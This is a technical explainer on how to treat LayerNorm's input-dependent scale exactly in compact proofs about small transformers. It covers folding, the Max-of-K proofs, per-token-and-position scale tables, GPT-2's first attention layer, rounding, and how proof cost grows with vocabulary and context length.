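# Exact handling of the LayerNorm scale in proofs about small transformers

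## LayerNorm, and what it means to prove something about a trained transformer

Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, is an operation inside transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. It takes the list of numbers that the network holds for a word, shifts them so that they average zero, and divides them by a measure of their spread. *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced the method and compared it with batch normalization, an older technique that rescales each quantity by its variance over the whole training set. LayerNorm instead computes the mean and spread from the single list it is normalizing. It makes training faster and more stable, and nearly every large language model uses it or a close relative.

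Because the divisor is computed from the vector, it changes with every input. This is not a problem when running the model, but it makes theorems about the model harder to prove, for example that a particular trained network answers correctly on at least 95% of all possible inputs. A short proof of such a theorem has to cover inputs that nobody has run, for which the divisor is unknown. The easy solution is to use loose upper and lower bounds on the divisor, but these are often too loose to prove the theorem.

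### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and can be whole numbers in a small experimental one. The set of all tokens is the vocabulary. The model stores a learned vector for each token, called the token embedding, and another for each position in the input, called the position embedding. At each position, the sum of the two is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. The stream is therefore an exact sum at every depth, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as the token embedding, plus the position embedding, plus the output of each earlier component.

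Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and its own, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each position's vector by a matrix and adds up the results using those weights. Two products of weight matrices control these steps. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") produces the scores, which determine where information comes from. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from there. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which are small networks that process each position separately.

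After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at a position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the largest logit is the model's prediction.

### LayerNorm in four steps

GPT-style models use the pre-LayerNorm layout, in which each layer normalizes a copy of the residual stream as its input and leaves the stream itself unchanged. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 25 LayerNorms: one before the attention layer and one before the MLP layer in each of its 12 blocks, and one before the unembedding. The first and last matter especially for proofs. The first acts on the sum of token and position embeddings, before any attention, and the last comes just before the logits.

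Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, split the operation into four steps. For a vector x with d entries:

1. Centre: subtract the mean of the entries from each entry.
2. Divide every entry by σ, the LayerNorm scale, which is the square root of the variance plus a small constant ε.
3. Multiply each entry by its own learned number, the gain γ.
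4. Add a learned vector, the bias β.

The constant ε only prevents division by a number close to zero. Formulas often leave it out, and some accounts, such as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), add it to σ instead of placing it under the root.

For x = (7, 1, 1, −1), ignoring ε, the mean is 2, so centring gives (5, −1, −1, −3). The squares of these entries average 36/4 = 9, so σ is 3. Dividing by σ gives (5/3, −1/3, −1/3, −1). Applying a gain of (2, 1, 3, 1) gives (10/3, −1/3, −1, −1), and adding a bias of (0, 0, 0, 1) gives (10/3, −1/3, −1, 0).

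### Folding leaves only the division

Centring is a matrix multiplication, with the same matrix for every input. Multiplying by the gain is another one, and the bias is a constant. Since the next layer begins by multiplying LayerNorm's output by its own weight matrix W, all three can move into that layer without changing the model's output. This is folding. In Wang's notation, where I is the identity matrix and **1** a column of ones,

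Wᵀ LN(x) = (1/σ(x)) · W̃ᵀx + Wᵀβ, with W̃ = (I − **11**ᵀ/d) · diag(γ) · W.

We can check the folding with the numbers above. Suppose one column of the next layer's weights is w = (1, 1, 0, 1). Applied to the LayerNorm output, it gives 10/3 − 1/3 = 3. Folding multiplies w by the gain, which gives (2, 1, 0, 1), and then subtracts the mean of that vector, which is 1. The folded weights are therefore (1, 0, −1, 0). Applied to the raw vector x, they give 7 − 1 = 6. Dividing by σ = 3 gives 2, and adding the bias's contribution of 1 gives 3, as before.

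The remaining step divides the vector at each position by one number, σ, and is the only nonlinear part of LayerNorm. Doubling x to (14, 2, 2, −2) doubles the numerator from 6 to 12, but it also doubles σ, so the quotient stays at 2. Adding (0, 8, 0, −8) to the original x is more awkward for proofs. The folded weights are zero only in those two places, so the numerator is still 6, but σ rises from 3 to 7 and the quotient falls from 2 to about 0.86. A change in a direction that the layer's weights ignore can therefore more than halve the layer's input, so anyone bounding that input has to keep track of the entire residual stream vector.

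Within a single layer, σ scales everything a component receives at a given position by the same factor, so it does not change which contribution is largest. Over several layers the factors multiply, as Wang points out, and the strength of a path through the network becomes uncertain by a further factor at each step. This difficulty would vanish if σ were constant. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) makes that assumption to write LayerNorm as one fixed matrix plus a bias, which can then be folded into the next layer.

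RMSNorm, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), is a close relative of LayerNorm that omits the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Adding the same number to every entry of x does not change LayerNorm's output, so one can subtract the mean from the embeddings and from every layer's output in advance. The residual stream then always has mean zero. On such vectors LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the same up to the gain and bias, so any technique for handling σ in a proof works for both. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) gives this argument for whole pre-LayerNorm transformers, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) applies the same subtraction to the weights of the preceding layer.

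Folding preserves what the model computes, so a theorem about the model's answers holds before and after it. Measurements on the weights themselves can change. Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 60 strongest links between attention heads in GPT-2 small by a common weight-based score, then folded LayerNorm, centred the weights that write to the stream, and listed them again. Only 16 links appeared in both lists. They also warn that TransformerLens, a widely used software library for studying transformers, used to fold by default when loading a model but stopped doing so in version 4.0.0 of September 2026.

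### Compact proofs: the Max-of-K study

You can always prove exactly how accurate a model is by running it on every possible input, counting the correct answers, and keeping the record of the computation as the proof. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the input. A compact proof proves a lower bound on a particular model's performance with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) introduced the approach for transformers, with AI safety as the long-term motive. The idea was that someone who has worked out how a network does its task should be able to skip most of the inputs.

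Such a proof consists of a program that takes the model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is a lower bound on the model's true average score, whatever the weights. The argument is short and people write it once, so the length of the proof is measured by the much longer record of running the program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the two competing qualities tightness, which is how close the bound comes to the true score, and compactness, which is how little computation it takes.

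Gross and colleagues chose the task Max-of-K, which is to output the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiment, each input was 4 numbers from 0 to 63, so there were 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The transformer had one layer, one attention head, no MLP, and a residual stream of width 32. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Average accuracy over all inputs was 0.9992.

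The trained models use a simple mechanism. The head gives more weight to larger numbers. Increasing a token by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of which token is in the last position, where the model produces its answer. The OV circuit then copies whatever received the weight. Position hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last token's embedding to the logits.

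Each of the three main proofs uses more of this knowledge than the one before. The first, brute force, uses none of it and runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and certifies the true figure, 0.9992.

The cubic proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. A sequence that mixes several wrong tokens therefore cannot harm the prediction more than the worst sequence that repeats only one of them, so the proof only needs to examine sequences with at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the last token, and one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of input length. The program computes the contributions of tokens and positions once, in separate tables, and assumes the least favourable arrangement where it does not check them all. This reduces the computation to about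 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and the certified accuracy is 0.953.

A subcubic proof can go through pairs of tokens but not triples. Gross and colleagues built 100 variants of such a proof, in which the program groups all tokens sufficiently far below the maximum and assumes that the group's worst member is present. The best-known setting in their comparison takes about 2²¹ operations and certifies an accuracy of 0.702.

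| Proof | Growth of cost (v tokens, k positions, width d) | Operations | Certified accuracy, mean of 151 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹·k·d | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | v³·k² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Subcubic | v²·k² + v²·d | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Subcubic, without the "mean+diff" step | v²·k² + v²·d | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

All four rows concern the same models, which are right 99.92% of the time. The 0.702 is a floor, and the thirty points between it and the truth measure what the proof gave away. The value of the cheaper proofs is clearer on longer inputs. For the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far beyond any computer, while the cubic proof still certifies 0.884 in under two minutes. (One gap stays open in all of them: the argument is about real numbers and the program uses rounded ones. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close it.)

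None of these models contains LayerNorm, which Gross and colleagues left to future work, along with MLP layers. The cubic proof relies on its absence. Without LayerNorm, an attention score is a token's contribution plus a position's contribution, and the program can tabulate each separately. The σ of the first normalization depends on token and position together, so dividing by it means the score no longer separates into a token term and a position term.

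Progress towards realistic models has been limited since then. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one could automatically build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal vectors across many layers into a common set of simpler features. The resulting bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for a full model, meaning they ruled nothing out.

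### Relaxation, and why a quotient suffers from it

Proofs that skip inputs depend on relaxation: replacing a nonlinear operation by simpler upper and lower bounds that hold over a whole set of inputs. The bounds are safe because they allow for every case that can occur, and they are loose because they also allow for cases that cannot. A quotient shows the problem in miniature. Suppose that a layer's input is a numerator divided by σ, and that there are only two possible inputs:

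- The true values are 2/1 = 2 and 6/3 = 2, so the quotient is always 2.
- Separate bounds put the numerator between 2 and 6 and σ between 1 and 3, so the quotient can be anything from 2/3 to 6.

The second line is true, but it loses the fact that a large numerator in LayerNorm typically comes with a large σ, since doubling a vector doubles both.

The Max-of-K proofs have the same problem even though they involve no division. The crudest relaxation of attention lets the head put all its weight on the worst token in the sequence, and it certifies an accuracy of 0%. The "mean+diff" step in the table addresses another case. When two terms depend on the same token, minimizing them separately lets that token take a different value in each. Moving the average of one term into the other before minimizing removes much of the error and raises the certified accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the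 same amount of computation.

Small errors also compound. Gross and colleagues replaced several weight matrices with simple approximations, each with a small error, and then assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound became trivial. A loose bound on LayerNorm's σ adds another such error at each position in each layer, which carries into the next layer.

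Researchers can avoid the loose quotient in three ways. They can compute σ exactly, which is feasible at the first normalization because σ depends only on the token and the position there. They can replace σ with a fixed number, but then have to account for the difference between the altered model and the original. Or they can work with a model that never divides by an input-dependent scale, either because it was trained without that division or because the division was removed afterwards. Heimersheim (2024) removed it from GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*.

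## Computing the scale exactly for every token and position

At position i, the input to the first normalization is just the sum of the token embedding e_t and the position embedding p_i. With a vocabulary of V tokens and n positions, this normalization therefore has at most V·n different inputs, however many sequences there are. A program can compute σ for each input in advance and look it up whenever the proof uses it. The resulting scale table holds an exact value where a relaxation would have an upper and a lower bound.

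### Building the table

The program starts from the trained model's token and position embeddings.

1. Subtract from each token embedding the mean of its entries, and do the same for each position embedding. The sum of two centred vectors is centred, so V + n subtractions take care of the centring for all V·n sums.
2. Compute the squared length |e_t|² of each token vector, the squared length |p_i|² of each position vector, and the dot product e_t·p_i for each pair.
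3. For each pair, compute σ(t,i)² = (|e_t|² + |p_i|² + 2 e_t·p_i)/d + ε, where d is the width of the residual stream. Take the square root and store it.
4. Divide e_t + p_i by σ(t,i). This gives the normalized vector u(t,i) that attention reads. The gain and bias are already in the attention weights, thanks to folding.
5. Keep the undivided sum e_t + p_i as well, for the skip path, which is the route by which the residual stream passes around the attention layer unchanged.

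The formula in step 3 expands the square of a sum. It gives the variance because the variance of a centred vector is its squared length divided by d. Most of the computation is in the dot products, which take V·n·d multiplications.

This example uses width 4 and ignores ε. The two tokens have centred embeddings A = (5, 1, −5, −1) and B = (3, 1, −1, −3). The two positions have embeddings (−2, 2, 2, −2) and (2, −2, −2, 2).

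| Token and position | Raw vector | σ | Normalized vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at position 1 | (3, 3, −3, −3) | 3 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| A at position 2 | (7, −1, −7, 1) | 5 | (1.4, −0.2, −1.4, 0.2) |
| B at position 1 | (1, 3, 1, −5) | 3 | (0.33, 1, 0.33, −1.67) |
| B at position 2 | (5, −1, −3, −1) | 3 | (1.67, −0.33, −1, −0.33) |

Both position vectors have squared length 16, so any difference in σ between the positions comes from the dot product. For B, the dot product is zero and σ is 3 at both positions. For A, it is −16 at position 1 and 16 at position 2, so σ² is (52 + 16 − 32)/4 = 9 at position 1 and (52 + 16 + 32)/4 = 25 at position 2. LayerNorm therefore divides the embedding of A by 3 at position 1 and by 5 at position 2 before it reaches the attention layer, which a table with one scale per token could not represent.

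A proof has to keep the raw and normalized vectors apart because they have different uses. For A at position 2, the stream carries (7, −1, −7, 1) forward, while attention reads a vector a fifth as long. Each raw vector is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so the program can store V + n vectors instead of the full table. The normalized vectors do not split up this way. Removing the mean from the skip path is safe only if everything that later reads the stream centres its input first. In a model with no final normalization, the skip path needs the original, uncentred embeddings.

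For all Vⁿ sequences of length n, the vector that the first attention layer reads at position i is exactly u(t,i), where t is the token at that position. The program proves this theorem with V·n calculations. A proof that starts from it introduces no slack at the first LayerNorm, so any slack in the final bound comes from later steps.

### From scales to attention scores

Suppose token t at position i is looking back at token s at position j. Leaving out biases, and writing W for the folded QK matrix, the attention score is

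(e_t + p_i)ᵀ W (e_s + p_j) / (σ(t,i) · σ(s,j)).

The numerator multiplies out into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The program can tabulate each part separately, as it would for a model without LayerNorm. Only the denominator ties token and position together, and the program computes it with two lookups. The same method works for what the head copies from position j. The program applies the OV circuit to the raw vector e_s + p_j and divides the result by σ(s,j).

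The published Max-of-4 models have no LayerNorm, but the task can illustrate the sizes involved if one were added before the attention layer. With 64 tokens and 4 positions, there would be 256 scales. The model answers at the last position, so only the 64 possible queries there matter. Pairing each query with the 256 combinations of key token and position gives 16,384 attention scores, compared with 16,777,216 sequences. Only 12,352 of the attention scores can occur, because the query and the key at the last position must come from the same token.

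The models that Gross and colleagues trained have no LayerNorm scale, so a 64 × 64 table for tokens and a 64 × 4 table for positions describe all their scores with 4,352 entries. Handling a first LayerNorm exactly would take almost four times as many entries, and this factor grows with the number of positions.

LayerNorm would also make position harder to ignore. Position matters so little in the published models that when Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the scores to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. With LayerNorm, deleting that part of the numerator would not remove position from the calculation, because p_i would still be inside σ. A token could attract more attention in one position than in another even if the QK circuit ignored position vectors. The scale table shows the size of this effect by listing σ for each token at every position.

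No compact proof published so far appears to use a scale table. The published proofs range from Max-of-K models to networks that do modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) reviews these proofs but discusses LayerNorm in only one sentence, noting that it has not yet been considered in detail and that one option is to train networks without it.

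The scale table is possible because tokens are discrete. Proofs about continuous ranges of inputs have to handle LayerNorm differently, because such a range contains infinitely many vectors and a list of σ values cannot cover it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a single input and certify statements about attention for a neighbourhood of small perturbations around it, for example that the same positions keep the most attention. They describe the neighbourhood as a geometric set and push that set through the transformer. Their method preserves two facts exactly: attention weights are non-negative and sum to one, and a centred vector has mean zero.

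### The exact first layer of GPT-2

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact formula for a real language model, GPT-2 small, although it uses the formula for explanation and not proof. The paper decomposes the model's first attention layer to study how early layers join up pieces of words, since GPT-2 receives a word like "Libertarian" as "Liber" and "tarian". Kamoda and colleagues wanted to infer this behaviour from the weights, without running the model on chosen examples. Earlier analyses of this kind had ignored LayerNorm.

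They first fold LayerNorm until only the division by σ is left. The model computes a query by multiplying the normalized vector at position i by a matrix and adding a bias, and it computes a key at each position j in the same way. The attention score is the dot product of query and key. Any product that involves the key's bias is the same for every j, and softmax ignores a constant added to all scores, so the key bias drops out. The query's bias survives. Write e_i for the embedding of the token at position i, σ_i for the scale there, and b for the query bias after multiplication by the key matrix. Leaving out transposes and a constant factor, the score is

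s(i,j) = (e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + p_i W e_j + e_i W p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (b e_j + b p_j) / σ_j.

The formula has six terms and contains no approximation. The four terms that compare the current position with an earlier one are divided by both σ_i and σ_j. The two terms with b depend only on the earlier position and are divided only by σ_j, because the model adds the query bias after the normalization. A large σ_j therefore pulls all six terms towards zero. A large σ_i shrinks only the four comparisons, which gives more relative weight to the two terms that don't depend on the current position's content.

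| Term | What it depends on | Divisor | What Kamoda and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_i W e_j | Both tokens | σ_i σ_j | Links pieces of the same word or name in some heads |
| p_i W p_j | Both positions | σ_i σ_j | Rises and falls like a wave, and is high for nearby positions |
| p_i W e_j | Current position, earlier token | σ_i σ_j | Small contribution |
| e_i W p_j | Current token, earlier position | σ_i σ_j | Small contribution |
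| b e_j | Earlier token | σ_j | Higher for rarer tokens, most clearly in some heads |
| b p_j | Earlier position | σ_j | Rises steadily with position, which favours recent tokens |

When the current token is "iens", "sap" with a space before it gets the highest value of the two-token term among all 50,257 tokens in heads 4 and 7, and it completes "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues also measured how well the term picks out pairs of tokens that often occur together in a large collection of web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88 on average. Head 1 scored 0.40, and its term is highest when the two tokens are identical.

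They also compared the position terms with the model's attention on real text. For the query at position 500, the prediction from position alone was close for head 7 but wrong for head 1, where the match between tokens matters much more. Head 1's token term ranges from about −50 to 100, while its term for the two positions ranges only from about −40 to 0.

Kamoda and colleagues come close to using a scale table when they plot the term p_i W p_j. Its numerator contains no token, but the term still depends on tokens through σ, so they take the mean, largest and smallest σ_j over the whole vocabulary at each earlier position. A proof could use the same largest and smallest values as rigorous bounds for an unknown token at a known position, or use the individual entries if those bounds were too loose.

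### What the scale does in GPT-2

Kamoda and colleagues found that the variation in LayerNorm's σ has an effect, most clearly at the first position, although researchers often treat LayerNorm as a nuisance when interpreting models. The variance of GPT-2's position embeddings is nearly constant except at the first position, where it is much higher, and the last, where it is much lower. They suspect that the low value at the last position comes from undertraining, since GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens.

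The high variance at the start increases attention to the first token because the score there is negative before the division, and dividing by a large σ_j brings it closer to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two positions both have a numerator of −6, with a σ_j of 1 at one and 3 at the other. Their scores are then −6 and −2, and softmax gives the position with the larger σ_j about 55 times as much weight. Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an if-then rule that boosts the earlier position's weight if it is the first in the context.

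The first token may serve as an attention sink, a place where a head can put attention that isn't useful elsewhere. In longer contexts, the terms that favour recent tokens can outweigh the boost to the first token. The attention sink is an interpretation of the weights, but the first position's embedding is in fact an outlier. In a proof, a single interval for σ that covers every position must therefore be wide enough to include the first one, whereas in the scale table the outlier affects only its own entries.

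The scale also depends on how common a token is. Kamoda and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.63 between the variance of a token's embedding and the token's frequency, so rare tokens tend to have longer vectors and LayerNorm divides them by more. When they applied LayerNorm to the token embeddings alone, the variance of the embeddings' lengths fell from 0.19 to 0.00. This is close to a mathematical necessity, since dividing a centred vector by its own σ always gives a length of about √d. The direction of the vector still carries information about frequency, since the term b e_j in head 7 has a rank correlation of −0.68 with frequency.

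In GPT-2, how much σ changes with position for a given token depends on the length of the position vectors and on the dot product e_t·p_i. Kamoda and colleagues found that the average covariance between token and position embeddings was 46 times smaller than the average variance of the token embeddings. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports a maximum cosine of 0.15 between token and position vectors, which occurs for a "glitch token" (an anomalous vocabulary entry). Gibson also shows that the position vectors vary only moderately in length after about the first 100 positions. Treating them as orthogonal to the token vectors and constant in length would make σ depend only on the token.

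If every cosine between e_t and p_i lies between −0.15 and 0.15, then the magnitude of 2 e_t·p_i is at most 15% of |e_t|² + |p_i|², because twice the product of two lengths never exceeds the sum of their squares. The true σ² is then within 15% of the value computed without the dot product, and the true σ is within about 8%. This is a valid worst-case bound, but it requires the largest absolute cosine over all pairs, and computing that takes the same V·n dot products as the exact table.

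On typical text the error is often smaller. According to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, the scale stays between 0.15 and 0.175. *Positional kernels of attention heads* replaces the exact keys with approximate ones that separate content from position, and finds that this typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to different positions. That is a good approximation for understanding the model, but a proof must also cover atypical cases, including rare tokens and the first position, where exact values are most useful.

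### Models that need one scale per token

Many newer models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. The rotation happens after the first normalization, so the input to that normalization is just the token embedding, and the formula simplifies to σ(t)² = |e_t|²/d + ε. The table then has V entries instead of V·n. GPT-2 small adds position vectors, so its table has 50,257 × 1,024 entries, or about 51 million.

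The same holds for any design in which position enters later or not at all. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score proportional to the distance between the two positions, and the T5 language model adds a position-dependent term to the scores. In these models, position therefore affects the scores but not σ. The formula for the scores is also simpler than GPT-2's, because the terms with p_i and p_j disappear. Kamoda and colleagues point out that models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no biases in these layers either, which removes the terms with b. For a model with ALiBi and no biases, only e_i W e_j / (σ_i σ_j) and the distance penalty remain.

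Engineers already use this property to run models faster. In *Transformer tricks*, Graef (2024) computes the first normalization and the resulting queries, keys and values once for every token in the vocabulary, and stores them in place of the embeddings. For Mistral-7B, this cuts the number of values read for these steps from about 25 million to 10,240 when the model processes one token at a time, and increases its total memory by 2%. The overall gain is at most 3% for a model with 32 layers, because the trick works only in the first layer. Graef notes that the trick doesn't work for models with added position vectors. In those models, a token's stored result would not be valid at every position, and a table for every pair of token and position would be far larger.

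Graef also covers models, such as Pythia and PaLM, in which the attention layer and the MLP of each block run in parallel on the same input. The first MLP's output then depends only on the token embedding, so Graef can precompute it as well. In a proof, the table of V scales would make the input to both the first attention layer and the first MLP exact. In the more common serial layout, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added its output, so its σ depends on the rest of the sequence.

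### What "exact" means on a computer

The formula for σ is exact, but σ is a square root and usually has infinitely many digits, so σ² is easier to work with. A computer stores each weight as a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so σ² is also a fraction, and a program that works with whole numbers can compute it without error.

A proof can enclose σ in a narrow interval. If σ² is 10, then σ lies between 3.1622 and 3.1623, because 3.1622² is just below 10 and 3.1623² is just above. Checking this takes two multiplications and no square root, and using more digits makes the interval as narrow as needed. The interval is technically a relaxation, but it is harmless compared with one that has to cover every token and position, which would run from 3 to 5 in the example with tokens A and B.

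A proof can also avoid the square root by comparing squares. For example, to prove that 9/√3 is larger than 7/√2, it is enough to show that 81/3 = 27 is larger than 49/2 = 24.5, since both original numbers are positive. This works well for deciding which of two positions receives the higher attention score in a model without a query bias, because both scores share the factor 1/σ_i, which cancels. With a query bias, σ_i stays in the comparison and adds another square root. Comparing squares can show which position gets the most weight after softmax, but the weights involve exponentials, and for those the proof needs intervals anyway.

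Ordinary floating-point arithmetic is faster than whole-number arithmetic, but the proof then has to account for rounding. In the common 32-bit format, each operation can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 in 100 million. For a stream of width 32, adding up the 32 squares can produce a relative error of roughly two in a million in σ², which becomes one in a million in σ. Widening each entry of the table by slightly more than that keeps the table valid. The expanded formula can lose more accuracy. If e_t and p_i nearly cancel, then |e_t|² + |p_i|² and 2 e_t·p_i are large numbers of opposite sign, and a small rounding error in either can be larger than the result. Adding the two vectors first and then squaring the entries of the sum is safer.

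ε also matters at this level of precision. GPT-2 uses an ε of 0.00001, which is about 0.04% of σ² when σ is around 0.16. That is small but still hundreds of times larger than the rounding error, so a table that omits ε has a larger error than rounding alone would cause.

Rounding also affects the rest of the proof, which has the same gap between real and rounded numbers as the Max-of-K proofs. Gross and colleagues explain that closing this gap requires showing that rounding changes the computed bound b by at most some amount δ, and the model's average score by at most δ′. The running program then scores at least b − δ − δ′. When the score is accuracy, each answer is either right or wrong, and rounding can change it only if the two largest logits are almost equal. Bounding δ′ therefore requires showing that this happens for few inputs.

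For the first normalization, a more direct way to get a theorem about the running program is to execute its own LayerNorm code on all V·n inputs and record the outputs bit for bit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), a theoretical study of which problems transformers can solve, uses a similar idea. If numbers have a fixed number of bits, LayerNorm has finitely many possible inputs, so a lookup table can replace it. That argument only requires the table to exist. A table for every vector of 32 numbers with 16 bits each would have 2⁵¹² rows, but the Max-of-4 example needs only 256 because no other vectors reach the first normalization. The recorded values depend on the order in which the hardware adds the entries, which can vary between graphics cards and even between batch sizes, so a theorem based on them holds only for runs that use the same order.

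## How the exact table lengthens proofs as vocabulary and context grow

The scale table itself is practical to store and compute. GPT-2 small's 51.5 million scales take up roughly 200 MB at four bytes each. *Building GPT-2 from scratch* lists the residual stream as 768 numbers wide, so the table is only a third larger than the model's token embedding matrix. Filling the table takes about 40 billion multiplications for the dot products, the same number as the model's unembedding step on a full context, because both multiply 1,024 vectors by a 50,257 × 768 matrix.

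The table grows in proportion to both vocabulary size and context length. A proof that uses it can grow faster, because every attention score involves two entries, one for the query and one for the key.

### Growth without LayerNorm

The published Max-of-K models provide a baseline. Gross and colleagues reran their proofs on models with longer inputs and, in one case, a larger vocabulary. The accuracies below are means over the trained models.

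| Input length | Vocabulary | Brute force, operations | Cubic, operations | Cubic, certified accuracy | Subcubic, operations | Subcubic, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 0.941 | 2²² | 0.705 |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.914 | 2²³ | 0.674 |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 0.882 | 2²⁴ | 0.622 |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.884 | 2²⁴ | 0.561 |

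Doubling the vocabulary makes the cubic proof eight times as long, and lengthening the context from 4 numbers to 20 makes it sixteen times as long. The bounds also get looser as the context grows. Between 4 and 20 numbers, the certified accuracy falls by seven points, while the models' actual accuracy falls by less than half a point.

### How the division ties token to position

The cubic proof requires that, for a fixed query, the attention score of token t at position i be a sum a_t + b_i, where a_t depends only on the token and b_i only on the position. A program can then find the highest possible score by maximizing a_t and b_i separately, which takes V + n comparisons.

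The split also simplifies the search for the worst order of a given set of tokens. Gross and colleagues prove that, once the positions are sorted by b_i, some worst order keeps equal tokens next to each other. Their program therefore checks only two orders for each combination of maximum, last token and one other token. They prove this by showing that the effect of swapping two tokens depends on which position has the larger b_i, whatever the tokens are.

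With a first normalization, the score becomes (a_t + b_i)/σ(t,i), where a_t and b_i are already divided by the query's own scale. Take the tokens A and B from the earlier example, where σ = 5 for A at position 2 and σ = 3 in the other three cases. Suppose the token parts a_t are 13.5 for A and 7.5 for B, and the position parts b_i are −1.5 for position 1 and 1.5 for position 2.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
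|---|---|---|
| A | 12/3 = 4 | 15/5 = 3 |
| B | 6/3 = 2 | 9/3 = 3 |

Before the division, both tokens score higher at position 2. Afterwards, A scores higher at position 1 and B at position 2, so no single ranking of the positions is right for both tokens. The swapping argument therefore fails, and finding the highest score takes V·n comparisons. For GPT-2, that means 51.5 million comparisons per query instead of 51,281.

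The number of different scores grows in the same way:

| Model | Query positions | Entries if scores split | Scores with exact σ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-of-4, 64 tokens | Last only | 4,352 | 16,384 | 3.8 |
| Max-of-20, 64 tokens | Last only | 5,376 | 81,920 | 15 |
| GPT-2 small | Last only | 2.6 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1,000 |
| GPT-2 small | All | 2.6 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 million |

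The last row compares roughly V² entries with (V·n)² scores for each attention head, so the ratio is close to the square of the context length. (Each position can only look backwards, which halves the larger number.) A program can compute any of these scores on demand instead of storing them all. The factor of a million applies to running time, and only in proof steps that have to go through every combination.

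### Finding the worst case position by position

A one-layer, attention-only model with a single head has a compact proof even when its scores do not split. The derivation below is an unpublished sketch that assumes the model has no final normalization. Its first step, multiplying through by the softmax denominator, also appears in Gross and colleagues' proofs.

Fix the query token q in the last position, the correct answer m, and one wrong answer w. The model prefers m to w if the logit of w minus the logit of m is negative. Call this difference Δ. Three quantities determine it:

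- D is what the direct path from the query token adds to Δ.
- s(t,j) is the exact attention score of token t at position j.
- r(t,j) is what the head would add to Δ if it put all its weight on token t at position j. It includes the division by σ(t,j).

The head's contribution is a weighted average of the r values, so

Δ = D + Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ,j)) · r(tⱼ,j) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ,j)).

Z is positive, so multiplying by it leaves the sign of Δ unchanged:

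Z·Δ = Σⱼ c(tⱼ,j), with c(t,j) = exp(s(t,j)) · (D + r(t,j)).

With q, m and w fixed, each term of this sum depends only on one position and the token there. A program can therefore maximize the sum by finding the token that gives the largest term at each position separately. These tokens together form an actual sequence, so the bound on Z·Δ is exact for this choice of q, m and w.

Max-of-K adds a constraint, because m is the correct answer only if it occurs in the sequence and nothing larger does. The program can handle this by fixing the number k of earlier positions that hold a smaller token, with m in the rest. It starts with m in every earlier position and computes how much the sum would rise at each position if the worst smaller token replaced m there. It then sorts these increases and adds the k largest to the sum. Adding the query's term gives the exact worst case for that k, and the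 same sort works for every k.

For example, let A be the correct answer and B a smaller token, set D to zero, and leave out the query's own term. Suppose A adds −6 to Δ before the division by σ, and B adds 6. Then c is −109 for A at position 1 and −24 at position 2, while for B it is 15 and 40. With A in both places the sum is −133. Putting B at position 1 raises the sum by 124, and putting it at position 2 raises the sum by 64. The worst sequence with one B is therefore B followed by A, with a sum of −9. The model still answers correctly, but by a much smaller margin than for A followed by B, where the sum is −69. Position 1 is the worst place for B, even though B attracts more attention at position 2, because B replaces A where A helps most.

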